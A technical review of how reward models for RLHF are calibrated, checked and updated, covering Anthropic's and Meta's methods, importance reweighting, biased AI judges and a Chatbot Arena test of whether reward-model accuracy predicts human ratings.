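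Counting how often the reward model scores a policy higher can also mislead. If a policy leads by 0.5 in every pair, the reward model scores it higher every time, but people would choose it 62% of the time. A forecast that used calibration properly would calculate the win probability for each pair and average these probabilities, which none of the three forecasts does.

Reward models trained on mixed data had been slightly underconfident on held-out pairs. Underconfidence alone would make the forecasts too low, so the calibration curve did not indicate the overestimate.

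A developer can avoid the largest identified error with fairly little effort by scoring the policy on its own conversations with people. People have to talk to the policy but not rate it.

### A cheaper check with two reward models

Human comparisons of many versions are slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also tried a check that needs no new ratings. They split the comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. One model supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, and the other only scored the resulting policy. The second model shouldn't reward the policy for exploiting quirks that the first model learned from its half of the data. Because each model's zero point is arbitrary, the team first subtracted each model's average score on held-out samples from its scores.

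The two scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the score from the reward model used in training rose above the other. The team ran the check on policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and scored each with second reward models of seven sizes. Larger reward models were more robust. Replies in these runs were limited to 32 tokens, compared with 128 in the main ones, so a bias towards long answers had little room to appear.

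Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the check could miss errors that both reward models share. Suppose, for example, that each model's score is the sum of true quality, an error shared by both models and an error specific to that model. Assume these parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 respectively. If a developer selects outputs by the first model's score, each extra point of that score corresponds to an average increase of 0.75 in the second model's score but only 0.5 in true quality. The first model therefore overstates the gain by 0.5 points, and the check detects 0.25 of them.

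Shared errors were likely in this project because the same crowdworkers had judged replies from the same kinds of model in both halves of the data. A test question about how US presidential elections work may be an example. Anthropic's researchers had written two answers, one that admitted ignorance and a fluent one that got the number of electors wrong. The reward models strongly preferred the wrong answer. The 52-billion-parameter model's three most confident mistakes on this test set all involved a similar choice between an answer that admitted ignorance and a fluent but false one.

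The team noted that human-written answers may have been unlike anything in the training data. But it also hadn't expected crowdworkers to fact-check much. If they rarely did, reward models trained on either half would probably make the same mistake, and the check would show them agreeing.

### Retraining every week

Bai and colleagues blamed the problems at high scores on a lack of training data there. To fix this, they had crowdworkers rate the newest assistants, added these comparisons to the existing data, and trained a new reward model and policy. They repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 more helpfulness comparisons. Because RLHF makes a model's replies less varied, Anthropic kept several versions in use at once. Meta also gathered ratings in weekly batches for Llama 2.

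The final reward model was 74% accurate on held-out pairs from the original model, 70% on pairs collected with best-of-N selection and 67% on pairs from the RLHF assistants. It scored the replies in each successive set higher than those in the set before. The team concluded that better replies were harder to tell apart.

Accuracy can fall in this way without calibration getting worse. If every pair in a set had the same score gap, a perfectly calibrated model would reach these accuracies at gaps of 1.05, 0.85 and 0.71. A developer would need a separate calibration curve for each set to find out whether calibration also worsened.

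Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant retrained weekly to one trained on the earlier data alone. But the newer assistant also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To rule out these differences as the cause, the team trained two reward models on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One used only pairs from the original model, while the other used about 15,000 pairs from each of three sources: the original model, best-of-N selection and the RLHF assistants. The team then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings, and crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mixed data.

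This is good evidence that including better outputs helps when the number of comparisons is fixed. The evidence for weekly retraining itself is weaker. Only a third of the mixed data came from the RLHF assistants, and another third came from best-of-N selection, which doesn't require a retrained policy. Crowdworkers may also have rated the newer data more carefully, since the team believed they had probably improved during the project. Because the experiment measured which policy people preferred, it can't show whether retraining made the forecasts more accurate.

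### Calibration errors of 2026 reward models

Bai and colleagues presented calibration as a curve. Several 2026 papers report expected calibration error instead, but most do not measure it against fresh human ratings.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces OPRM, a reward model that assigns a probability to each grade from 1 to 9. Training on comparisons reduced the calibration error of a 32-billion-parameter model from 26.7 points to 10.6. Adding labels of good, normal or bad to the training data reduced it to 5.2.

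In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 replies from real chatbot conversations. An AI model sorted the users' next messages by how satisfied the users seemed. After training, the team fitted an intercept and a slope on half of a public benchmark and found an error of 2.8 points on the other half. The low error shows that this correction worked on material of the same kind but may not carry over to other material.

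*RewardUQ* trained its models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences. It chose training settings that kept the error below 5 points on UltraFeedback's validation data, then tested the models on a different benchmark.

| Reward model | Error (points) | Test material | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-based models, 0.6B and 4B | Under 10 | RewardBench | The benchmark's preset better answers |
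| OPRM, 32B | 10.6 | RewardBench | Labels that GPT-4o and people had verified |
| OPRM with quality labels, 32B | 5.2 | RewardBench | Labels that GPT-4o and people had verified |
| WildReward model | 2.8 | RM-Bench, normal difficulty | The benchmark's preset better answers |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 8.8 | RM-Bench, normal difficulty | The benchmark's preset better answers |
| FxAI-DM, 26B | 7.4 | Maths answers from a policy in training | Answer key |
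| FxAI-DM, 26B | 11 | The same, on harder problems | Answer key |

These figures don't form a ranking. OPRM's error concerns broad grades of quality, for example, and FxAI-DM's concerns whether a single answer is correct.

Two other papers use human judgments but measure something else. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares a predicted range of scores with repeated human ratings of the same outputs. Its model more often predicted several separate clusters of scores when people disagreed strongly. *DualEval* (2026) tests two reward models against human preferences on prompts from a chatbot arena. Its results on 376 general prompts are ranking accuracies rather than calibration errors, with one model picking the human favourite 74% of the time and the other 60%.

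In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured the calibration of FxAI-DM while the policy was changing. FxAI-DM predicts the probability that a maths answer is correct. They fitted the intercept and slope of its correction on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, then kept them fixed while training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. Over 25,600 of the policy's answers, the error was 7.4 points, about half that of an ordinary AI judge built on the same language model. The average prediction stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training. This is encouraging evidence that a correction can still work under some distribution shift, although the run lasted only 100 training steps and the answers were graded against a key, so raters could not disagree.

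Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested the raw scores of Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on 26 million comparisons. When they converted each answer's score directly into a probability, only 47% of the answers given a 90% probability were correct. Scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero point, so these probabilities can be wrong even if the model's predictions for pairs are good.

FxAI-DM's correction was less accurate on problems that the policy mostly failed. Its average predicted probability of a correct answer on these problems was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. FxAI-DM still ranked answers well, scoring a correct answer above a wrong one about 89% of the time. Its probabilities were too high because the labelled answers used to fit the correction came from both easy and hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor recommend refitting the correction on about a hundred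 labelled answers to hard problems.

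## Llama 2 and after: updating a reward model as the chatbot changes

In 2023, Meta scaled up the weekly retraining that Anthropic had tried a year earlier. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained openly released chatbots with up to 70 billion parameters. Annotators made about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last, and the final three weeks supplied 45% of the data.

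For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, picked the better of two answers from different versions of the chatbot, and rated how much better it was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta used answers from its latest chatbots because it expected a reward model to lose accuracy quickly on kinds of answers missing from the model's training data. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used them to produce five successive versions of the chatbot.

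Meta held out 1,000 examples from each batch. The table shows each reward model's ranking accuracy on its own kind of comparison.

| Annotator's preference | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the clearest preferences matters most for improving the chatbot. As at Anthropic, answers became harder to tell apart as they improved, and near-ties became much more common over the 14 weeks. This lowers a reward model's overall accuracy even if its accuracy within each group stays the same. The helpfulness model would score 66% on a test set divided equally among the four groups, but 62% if the groups made up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs, from the clearest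 preferences to the near-ties. Meta also asked annotators to write harder prompts as the project went on. A developer who follows one accuracy figure from batch to batch can't separate these changes from a decline in the reward model.

Meta also used the strength of each preference in training. It subtracted a margin m from the score gap, so that the loss became

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)))]

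In the stronger of two versions, the margin m was 3 for the clearest preferences, falling to 2, 1 and 0 as preferences became less clear. This raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% and barely changed it on near-ties. But the margin damages calibration, as the formula implies. Suppose 73% of raters prefer A, and every rater calls their choice slightly better. Without a margin, the score gap that minimizes the loss is 1, which correctly predicts 73%. With a margin of 1, that gap is about 1.64, which predicts 84%. For a pair that splits 90 to 10 with a margin of 3, the prediction exceeds 99%. Meta saw the scores move towards two extremes and recommended more work on calibration, since PPO can be sensitive to such changes.

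### The check against 7-point ratings

Meta checked whether the scores were meaningful for single answers by comparing them with human ratings. Three annotators rated answers to a separate set of prompts on a scale of 1 to 7. The average reward-model score rose with the human rating for both helpfulness and safety, and Touvron and colleagues concluded that the reward models were well calibrated overall.

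The result supports using the scores on single answers, since better answers scored higher on average across different prompts. But it is weaker than calibration in the sense used here, because Meta's chart shows the average score at each rating, while a calibration check measures the average rating at each score. Suppose scores and ratings are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5. The average score then rises steadily with the rating, as in Meta's chart. But answers that score two standard deviations above the mean have ratings that average only one standard deviation above the mean, so a developer who reads the scores as forecasts will expect twice the true improvement. The chart also doesn't show how likely people are to prefer one answer to another.

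Another of Meta's experiments shows that a reward model's scores can shift substantially while its ranking accuracy barely changes. Meta added a training term to help the safety model separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Ranking accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe answers that scored below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 73% to 90%. The level of the scores mattered because Meta used the safety score in place of the helpfulness score whenever the safety score fell below 0.15. On the test set, 89% of the answers below this threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low.

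Meta also used average scores to choose between candidate chatbots, and confirmed the major versions with human evaluations. As a safeguard, it also scored the chatbots with a second reward model trained on public data, and saw no divergence between the two sets of scores. The reward models still favoured Meta's chatbot more than other judges did. Its win rate against ChatGPT was above 60% with GPT-4 as the judge, and higher with the reward models. In the human evaluation, people preferred the largest Llama 2 chatbot in 36% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called the rest ties. The human evaluation used different prompts, so reward-model error may explain only part of the difference.

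### Refitting on new ratings

For each update, Meta collected ratings of the current chatbot's answers, added them to the old data and retrained the reward model. The reward model's accuracy rose as the data grew, but each batch added both more comparisons and newer ones, so the trend can't show which helped. Anthropic compared old data with an equal amount of mixed old and new data, so its experiment is better evidence that newer outputs help.

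In the error bound from *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), more comparisons improve the reward model's fit to the kind of data it was trained on, while comparisons closer to the current policy's outputs reduce a separate term for the mismatch between training and use. The paper gives no rule for dividing a developer's budget between the two.

Repeated refitting seems to have diminishing returns. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated refitting with AlpacaFarm's simulated raters. Over-optimisation tended to decrease each round as the reward models came closer to the simulated preferences, but the policy's gains also shrank. Restarting the policy from the base model each round, as Meta did for each new version, was robust but limited how far the policy could be optimised. Policies that started from other points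 often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

A developer must also decide which of the new outputs to check. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), the team faced this choice with a predictor of how much a proposed experiment would improve a model. Reinforcement learning favours proposals that the predictor rates highly, so the team paused training at intervals, ran some of the current policy's top-rated proposals, and recorded the real gains. They added these records to the predictor's prompt instead of retraining it. The work required depends on how many experiments the team runs, not how many proposals the policy generates. This approach finds overrated proposals efficiently but will rarely find good proposals that the predictor underrates. Measured gains are also less ambiguous than the human ratings used to check a chatbot's reward model.

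### Reweighting old ratings

If new ratings are too expensive, a developer can use importance weighting to make the old comparisons count according to how closely they resemble the current policy's outputs. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this to reward models. Suppose the old policy wrote both answers in a comparison. The weight is then

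w = [P_new(A) / P_old(A)] × [P_new(B) / P_old(B)]

where P_new and P_old are the probabilities of each answer under the two policies. Training minimises the average of w × loss. If the new policy is twice as likely to write each answer, for example, the comparison counts four times. With unlimited data, the weighted average equals the average loss on pairs from the new policy, provided that people's preferences between any two given answers have not changed.

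The weights matter because a reward model can't match raters perfectly on every kind of answer. Ordinary training minimizes the model's average error on the old policy's answers. Adding the weights makes training minimize average error on the new policy's answers instead, even if the model then fits the old ones less well. With unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to match raters everywhere would learn the same scores with or without the weights.

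Reweighting reduces the amount of useful data. Suppose 10% of the old policy's answers use bulleted lists, compared with 90% of the new policy's. Of 100 old answers with human ratings, 10 have lists and a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, while 90 have no lists and a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The weights produce the right mix, but most of the total weight now rests on 10 answers. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted ratings would give the same precision:

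effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 100² / (10 × 81 + 90 × 1/81) ≈ 12

The 100 old ratings are therefore worth about 12 new ones. The loss is greater for comparisons, because the weights of the two answers multiply. A pair has a weight of 81 if both answers use lists, 1 if only one does and 1/81 if neither does. On the same assumptions, 100 old comparisons are worth about 1.5 new ones.

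If no old answer used a list, reweighting can't recover any information about lists. The effective sample size doesn't reveal this problem, because all 100 old answers would have the same weight and the formula would give 100. The average weight is a better warning sign, since it should be close to 1 and would be about 0.1 here. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the mathematical condition for reweighting always holds, but a style that the old policy used once in a billion answers will almost certainly be missing from the data.

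Ackermann and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the weighted reward model can be than the best available one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the extra loss is at most

4 × W × R + W × C × √((2/N) × ln(2/δ))

where W is the largest weight, N the number of comparisons, C the largest possible loss on one pair, and R a measure of how easily this type of reward model fits random noise. The second term grows in proportion to W and shrinks with √N, so doubling the largest weight takes four times as many comparisons to offset.

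Developers can reduce the variation by raising the weights to a power below 1. A power of 0.5 turns the weights in the list example into 3 and 1/3, which raises the effective sample size from 12 to 36. But answers with lists then carry 50% of the total weight instead of 90%, so the correction is only partial.

### Did reweighting help?

The full procedure has four steps.

1. Train a reward model on comparisons of the starting model's answers.
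2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 samples.
3. Calculate the weights for the new policy and retrain the reward model on the old comparisons.
4. Reset the critic, measure the KL penalty from the new policy instead of the starting model, and return to step 2.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries and short chatbot tasks. They used an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model instead of human raters to label about 278,000 pairs and to evaluate the final policies against reference answers.

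| Policy | Task | Win rate, ordinary training | Win rate, three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B | Summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8B | Summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia, 6.9B | Summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia, 1B | Chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The procedure clearly beat ordinary training, but the weights were probably not the main reason. In all the language-model runs in the table, the team raised the weights to the power 0.001. A pair of answers that had become 10²⁴ times less likely should have counted for almost nothing, but with this exponent it still counted about 95% as much as a pair whose probability had not changed.

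A separate set of experiments with the smallest model, with one run per method, supports the same conclusion. Ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Keeping the original reward model but moving the reference point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full procedure reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Moving the reference point alone therefore produced about two-thirds of the three-stage procedure's gain. The two-stage procedure's 1.1-point advantage over moving the reference point alone is smaller than the usual variation between runs, which was 2 to 3 points in the main experiment. The ablations also didn't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so they can't isolate the effect of the weighting.

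The clearest evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem where the team used the full weights. The policy chose points on a plane, and the reward model was a tiny neural network. Ordinary training raised the true reward and then lowered it, while three reweighted stages came close to the best possible policy. Whole texts are much harder to reweight because their probability ratios multiply over every token. Reweighting has also failed as a way to evaluate new policies from old outputs, as the section on Causal Judge Evaluation describes.

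Other methods update the reward model on the new policy's outputs without asking people to rate them. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a small added component feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model, and the developer updates this component in every round. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's scores to sort the policy's answers into good and bad, drops the ambiguous ones and trains the reward model on the rest. It also calibrates a value estimator to the reward model's average score for a group of answers, rather than to human ratings. If the reward model consistently overrates a new style, training on its own scores may reinforce the error.

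Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind, which generates ten answers to each prompt and treats the most common meaning as the preferred one. It did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four settings.

### Calibration when prompts or responses change

The case for updating depends on an old reward model becoming unreliable on new outputs. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, using a small public reward model and OpenAI's summary comparisons. They machine-translated the posts (the prompts), the summaries (the responses) or both into French, Spanish and German.

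| Posts | Summaries | Ranking accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 |

Unfamiliar prompts did little harm and slightly reduced the calibration error, whereas unfamiliar responses made both measures clearly worse. This matters for RLHF because training changes the chatbot's responses even when the prompts stay the same.

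The team also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random to vary the size of the shift. With moderate changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With extreme changes, confidence fell as well, and calibration was better than on the original summaries. This better calibration is of little practical use, since a reward model can be well calibrated on gibberish by predicting close to 50% for every pair. The original human preferences may also not apply to such scrambled text. Results on the translated summaries were similar to those on summaries with about 15% of their words changed, where the reward model was overconfident.

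A trained policy's answers are usually fluent, so they may well fall in the moderate range too. But neither translation nor random noise imitates a policy that learns to raise its score. The study also used only one reward model and leaves other models and kinds of shift to future work.

LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone, using

energy = −log(exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

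Higher energy is meant to indicate less familiar material. A pair with translated summaries had higher energy than an ordinary pair 73% of the time. A threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group misclassified 71% of the other.

The formula also makes energy a poor way to detect over-optimisation. Higher scores mean lower energy, so a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model will produce answers that look more familiar by this measure. Having people rate a small sample of the new answers would work better.

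### Updating during training

Meta refitted its reward models between versions of the chatbot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, refit theirs at every training step. The policy in their experiment is an AI judge that writes a critique of two answers and then picks one. They found that judges often picked the right answer but wrote a flawed critique, which happened in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

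They therefore rewarded the judge for a correct choice and gave it a bonus if its main criticisms matched those a person had written. Only part of the training data had human critiques, so the team trained a second model to predict the reward for the rest. At each step, the judge wrote new critiques, and an AI model compared some of them with the human ones. The team used these comparisons to update the second model before it scored the remaining critiques.

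The team froze one version of the predictor at the start and kept updating another. The two were about equally accurate at first, but the frozen one gradually got worse as the judge changed, while the updated one stayed accurate. Judges trained with the updated predictor also did better than those trained with the frozen one. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the whole scheme made each training step 26% longer.

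The method needs no new human work during training because one human critique can serve as a reference for many generations of AI critiques. Comparisons are harder to reuse because a preference between two old answers doesn't directly show which of two new ones is better. The human critiques can still go out of date if the judge's critiques start to include valid problems that the human writer missed.

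The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with Gemini 2.5 Pro's assessment of how similar the critiques were. They checked 49 examples by hand, and Gemini's assessment was right on 45. The result is therefore good evidence that a fixed predictor can become outdated, but it doesn't measure calibration against human ratings.

Agnihotri and Kapoor found much less need for updating, since their fixed correction for maths answers held up reasonably well as the policy changed. But their ground truth was an answer key, not human ratings. A change in the policy's style doesn't affect whether an answer is correct, but it may change how people react to it.

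Even when answers were checked against answer keys or other objective tests, the correction worked better in some subjects than in others. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the correction fitted on maths to four other kinds of task. The calibration error fell in all four, but it was still 14 points for code. Refitting the correction on 100 code examples reduced the error to 9 points. An ordinary AI judge built on the same language model became less well calibrated on all four tasks when given its own correction fitted on maths.

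Better calibration also didn't clearly produce a better policy. The policy trained with the calibrated predictor solved 76.8% of test problems and the one trained with the ordinary judge solved 75.5%, a difference within the noise. In 57% of the training groups, the policy's eight answers to a problem were all right or all wrong, which left little for a better predictor to distinguish.

### Adding a biased judge's labels

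Developers can also stretch a small set of human ratings by adding an AI judge's verdicts. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* gives a formula for the distortion that arises when the judge's errors correlate with features of the answers. For each pair, let δ be the judge's probability that A is better minus the share of people who prefer A. Let X be the difference between the two answers in the features that the reward model uses, such as length or politeness. The distortion depends on

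b = average of (δ × X)

If the judge overrates longer answers, for example, δ and length rise together, and the reward model learns to overvalue length.

A judge can pass a calibration test and still cause this problem once the developer changes which pairs it labels. Suppose A is always the longer answer. The judge overstates people's preference for A by 10 percentage points on coding questions and understates it by 10 on general questions, so the errors cancel in an equal mix. If the developer then uses coding questions for 80% of the new labels because they look more informative, the judge overstates the preference for longer answers by an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points.

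The proposed remedy uses a separate set of human labels and models the judge's bias explicitly:

judge's log-odds = human reward difference + judge's deviation

It fits both parts together and chooses which pairs the judge labels. It favours pairs that are informative about human preferences after accounting for the judge's deviation, and prioritises features that would most change the policy. If the judge's deviation follows exactly the same pattern as a feature, no number of the judge's labels can show how much people value that feature. In that case only human labels can separate the two, so they are most valuable where the judge's bias most resembles a real preference.

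The researchers tested the method on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two chatbots' answers. They used 17 AI judges, with 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. "Regret" in the table is how far the resulting policy falls short of one based on a much larger set of human preferences.

| How the developer chose pairs for the judge | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
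|---|---|---|
| No judge labels | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Pairs with the most uncertain outcome | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most informative, ignoring the judge's bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Most informative, allowing for the judge's bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Allowing for the bias when choosing pairs reduced regret by 29%, but accuracy on human choices hardly changed. Choosing the most uncertain pairs, a common strategy, was much worse than choosing at random. The experiment used mathematical policies that chose among existing answers, and the human benchmark was a fitted model, so the results don't show how much a trained chatbot would improve.

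The method also needs enough past data to estimate how the judge's labels differ from people's. In a simulation with 960 new human labels and 960 new judge labels, ignoring the judge's bias when choosing pairs worked better when past data were scarce. The two approaches were about equal with roughly 960 past examples, and accounting for the bias worked better with twice that many.

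## Chatbot Arena: do reward-model test scores predict how people rate the trained model?

According to *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), developers commonly choose between reward models by comparing their ranking accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, but whether accuracy predicts how good the trained policy will be is an open question. A direct test is expensive because it requires training a separate policy with each reward model and having people rate all of them. A team at UC Berkeley ran such a test in 2024 using Chatbot Arena.

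### Blind votes

On Chatbot Arena's public website, a visitor types a prompt, two randomly chosen chatbots answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. The site hides the chatbots' names until after the vote. It fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes to give each chatbot an Arena Score in Elo points.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part contains 16,038 past votes on pairs of answers from 20 leading chatbots. The other contains 2,555 questions in subjects such as maths and coding, each with 32 answers that a program can mark as right or wrong. The team then tested whether a reward model's results on this benchmark predict how people rate a policy trained with that reward model.

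### One policy for each reward model

The team chose nine popular general-purpose reward models with high scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark. They ranged from 7 to 340 billion parameters. Each one supplied the training data for its own copy of the same policy, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

1. The team collected 8,000 prompts, of which 7,000 came from Arena users and 1,000 from two sets of exam and maths questions.
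2. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, or 128,000 in total.
3. Each reward model scored all the responses. Its top-scoring response to each prompt became the preferred one, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The team used the same random ranks for all nine reward models.
4. The team trained one policy on each reward model's 8,000 pairs.
5. The nine policies and three unmodified Llama models competed on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. Visitors cast 12,190 votes, about 2,000 per model.

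The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. It treats the change in a response's probability as a score:

implied score = β × log(probability under the policy in training / probability under the starting model)

DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry loss, so training makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The team set β to 0.1, so an implied score gap of 1 requires the ratio between the two responses' probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000. Small changes per token can compound to a factor that large, since a 5% change at each of 200 tokens is almost enough.

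DPO used only the order of the reward model's scores here, so the experiment can test whether ranking accuracy matters, but not whether calibration does. Only the starting policy's responses were scored, which gave the trained policies less opportunity to exploit the reward models' errors than PPO would have.

### Which measures predicted the votes

| Reward model | Accuracy on Arena votes | Accuracy on right/wrong answers | Arena Score of trained policy |
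|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| None (unmodified policy) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
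| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

The best trained policy scored 44 points above the worst, so people would prefer it about 56% of the time. Four policies scored slightly below the unmodified model, but the differences are within the margin of error. The largest reward model produced the lowest-scoring policy.

Frick and colleagues found that ranking accuracy was the best predictor of the final scores among the measures based on Arena votes. Three measures of how well a reward model reproduced the chatbots' win rates, or separated stronger chatbots from weaker ones, had some predictive value. Its ability to put the 20 chatbots in order had almost no predictive value.

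Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was the best of the nine reward models at ranking the chatbots but the least accurate on single pairs of responses. If a reward model's errors are mostly random, they cancel out over thousands of votes and the ranking comes out right, but they don't cancel out when the model picks one of 16 responses to a prompt. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary by Frick, Li and colleagues on Arena's website, suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose one for comparing chatbots.

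On questions with right and wrong answers, maths was the most predictive subject. A reward model's accuracy in maths had a correlation of 0.75 with the trained model's final Arena Score, compared with 0.71 for accuracy on Arena votes and 0.60 for average accuracy across the five subjects. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena Score. But the team had chosen reward models with high RewardBench scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any real relationship harder to detect.

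A reward model's scores in its weakest categories tended to predict how people rated the trained model better than its average score did. The team suggests that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

The benchmark's Brier score measures predictions of which chatbot ranks higher, not predictions about single pairs. In the published figures, it has almost no correlation with the outcome.

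### What nine policies can establish

Each correlation is based on nine policies. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval is 0.08 to 0.93 for a correlation of 0.71 and −0.66 to 0.66 for a correlation of zero, so even the contrast between accuracy and the ordering of chatbots is uncertain.

The result also depends heavily on the two Athene models. Without them, the correlation between accuracy on Arena votes and the final score falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Four of the benchmark's authors had worked on Athene, but the voters could not tell which reward model had trained which policy.

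The paper's headline correlation of 0.77 calls for further caution because the two main charts show at least 74 correlations. If these were independent and no measure had predictive value, the highest would still exceed 0.77 about 40% of the time. The measures overlap a good deal, so the actual chance is lower.

Collecting more votes would not improve this test much. Each Arena Score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and this noise accounts for less than a tenth of the variance between the nine scores. A better test would use more reward models and train several policies with each, because one policy per reward model isn't enough to separate the reward model's effect from chance variation in training.

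### Arena votes as a standard

Visitors ask about things that interest them, and blind voting prevents them from favouring a famous name. But the voters are not a random sample of chatbot users. They can also vote without checking the answers, so a fluent but wrong answer may win, as it could with Anthropic's crowdworkers. In this experiment, at least half of the voters voted only once, which makes it hard to identify careless raters.

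Voters also tend to prefer longer answers. A baseline that favours the longer answer matched 59.8% of the votes in the benchmark, a higher share than three of the nine reward models matched. To reduce the effect of this preference, Arena can include length and formatting in the Bradley-Terry fit and estimate each chatbot's score with these held equal. This adjustment reduced the best policy's lead over the unmodified model from 38 points to 32.

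The unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 1228, so training on 8,000 pairs closed about three-quarters of the gap between it and the 8-billion-parameter model. After the adjustment for style, training closed about 60% of the gap. Much of the remaining gain may still come from presentation, because the adjustment leaves out features such as tone. Later sections cover other uses of Arena data in calibration, including correcting finished reward models with Arena Scores and testing AI judges on Arena prompts.

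### Tests without human voters

Later studies compared more reward models or used reinforcement learning, but did not have people rate the policies. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) and *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the policies on benchmarks. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) evaluated them mainly with another reward model.

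| Test | Use of the reward model | Reward models compared | Judge of the outcome | Correlation between accuracy and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | Arena voters | 0.71 |
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | Benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 17 | Benchmarks | Low |
| Lai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 7 | Benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |
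| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 13 for each of four policies | Another reward model | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. Most have four answers to choose from, so random guessing scores 25% on these. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased conversations with real users, and checked that none overlapped with common benchmarks for trained policies.

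For the best-of-N test, the 8-billion-parameter policy Tulu 3 generated 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks. Each of the 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest for each question, and the team graded the selected answers. The correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-N scores was 0.87, with a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.91, far narrower than the interval for the nine Arena policies. The close link makes sense because both tests require a reward model to pick the best of a few finished answers, and the policy doesn't change in response to the scores.

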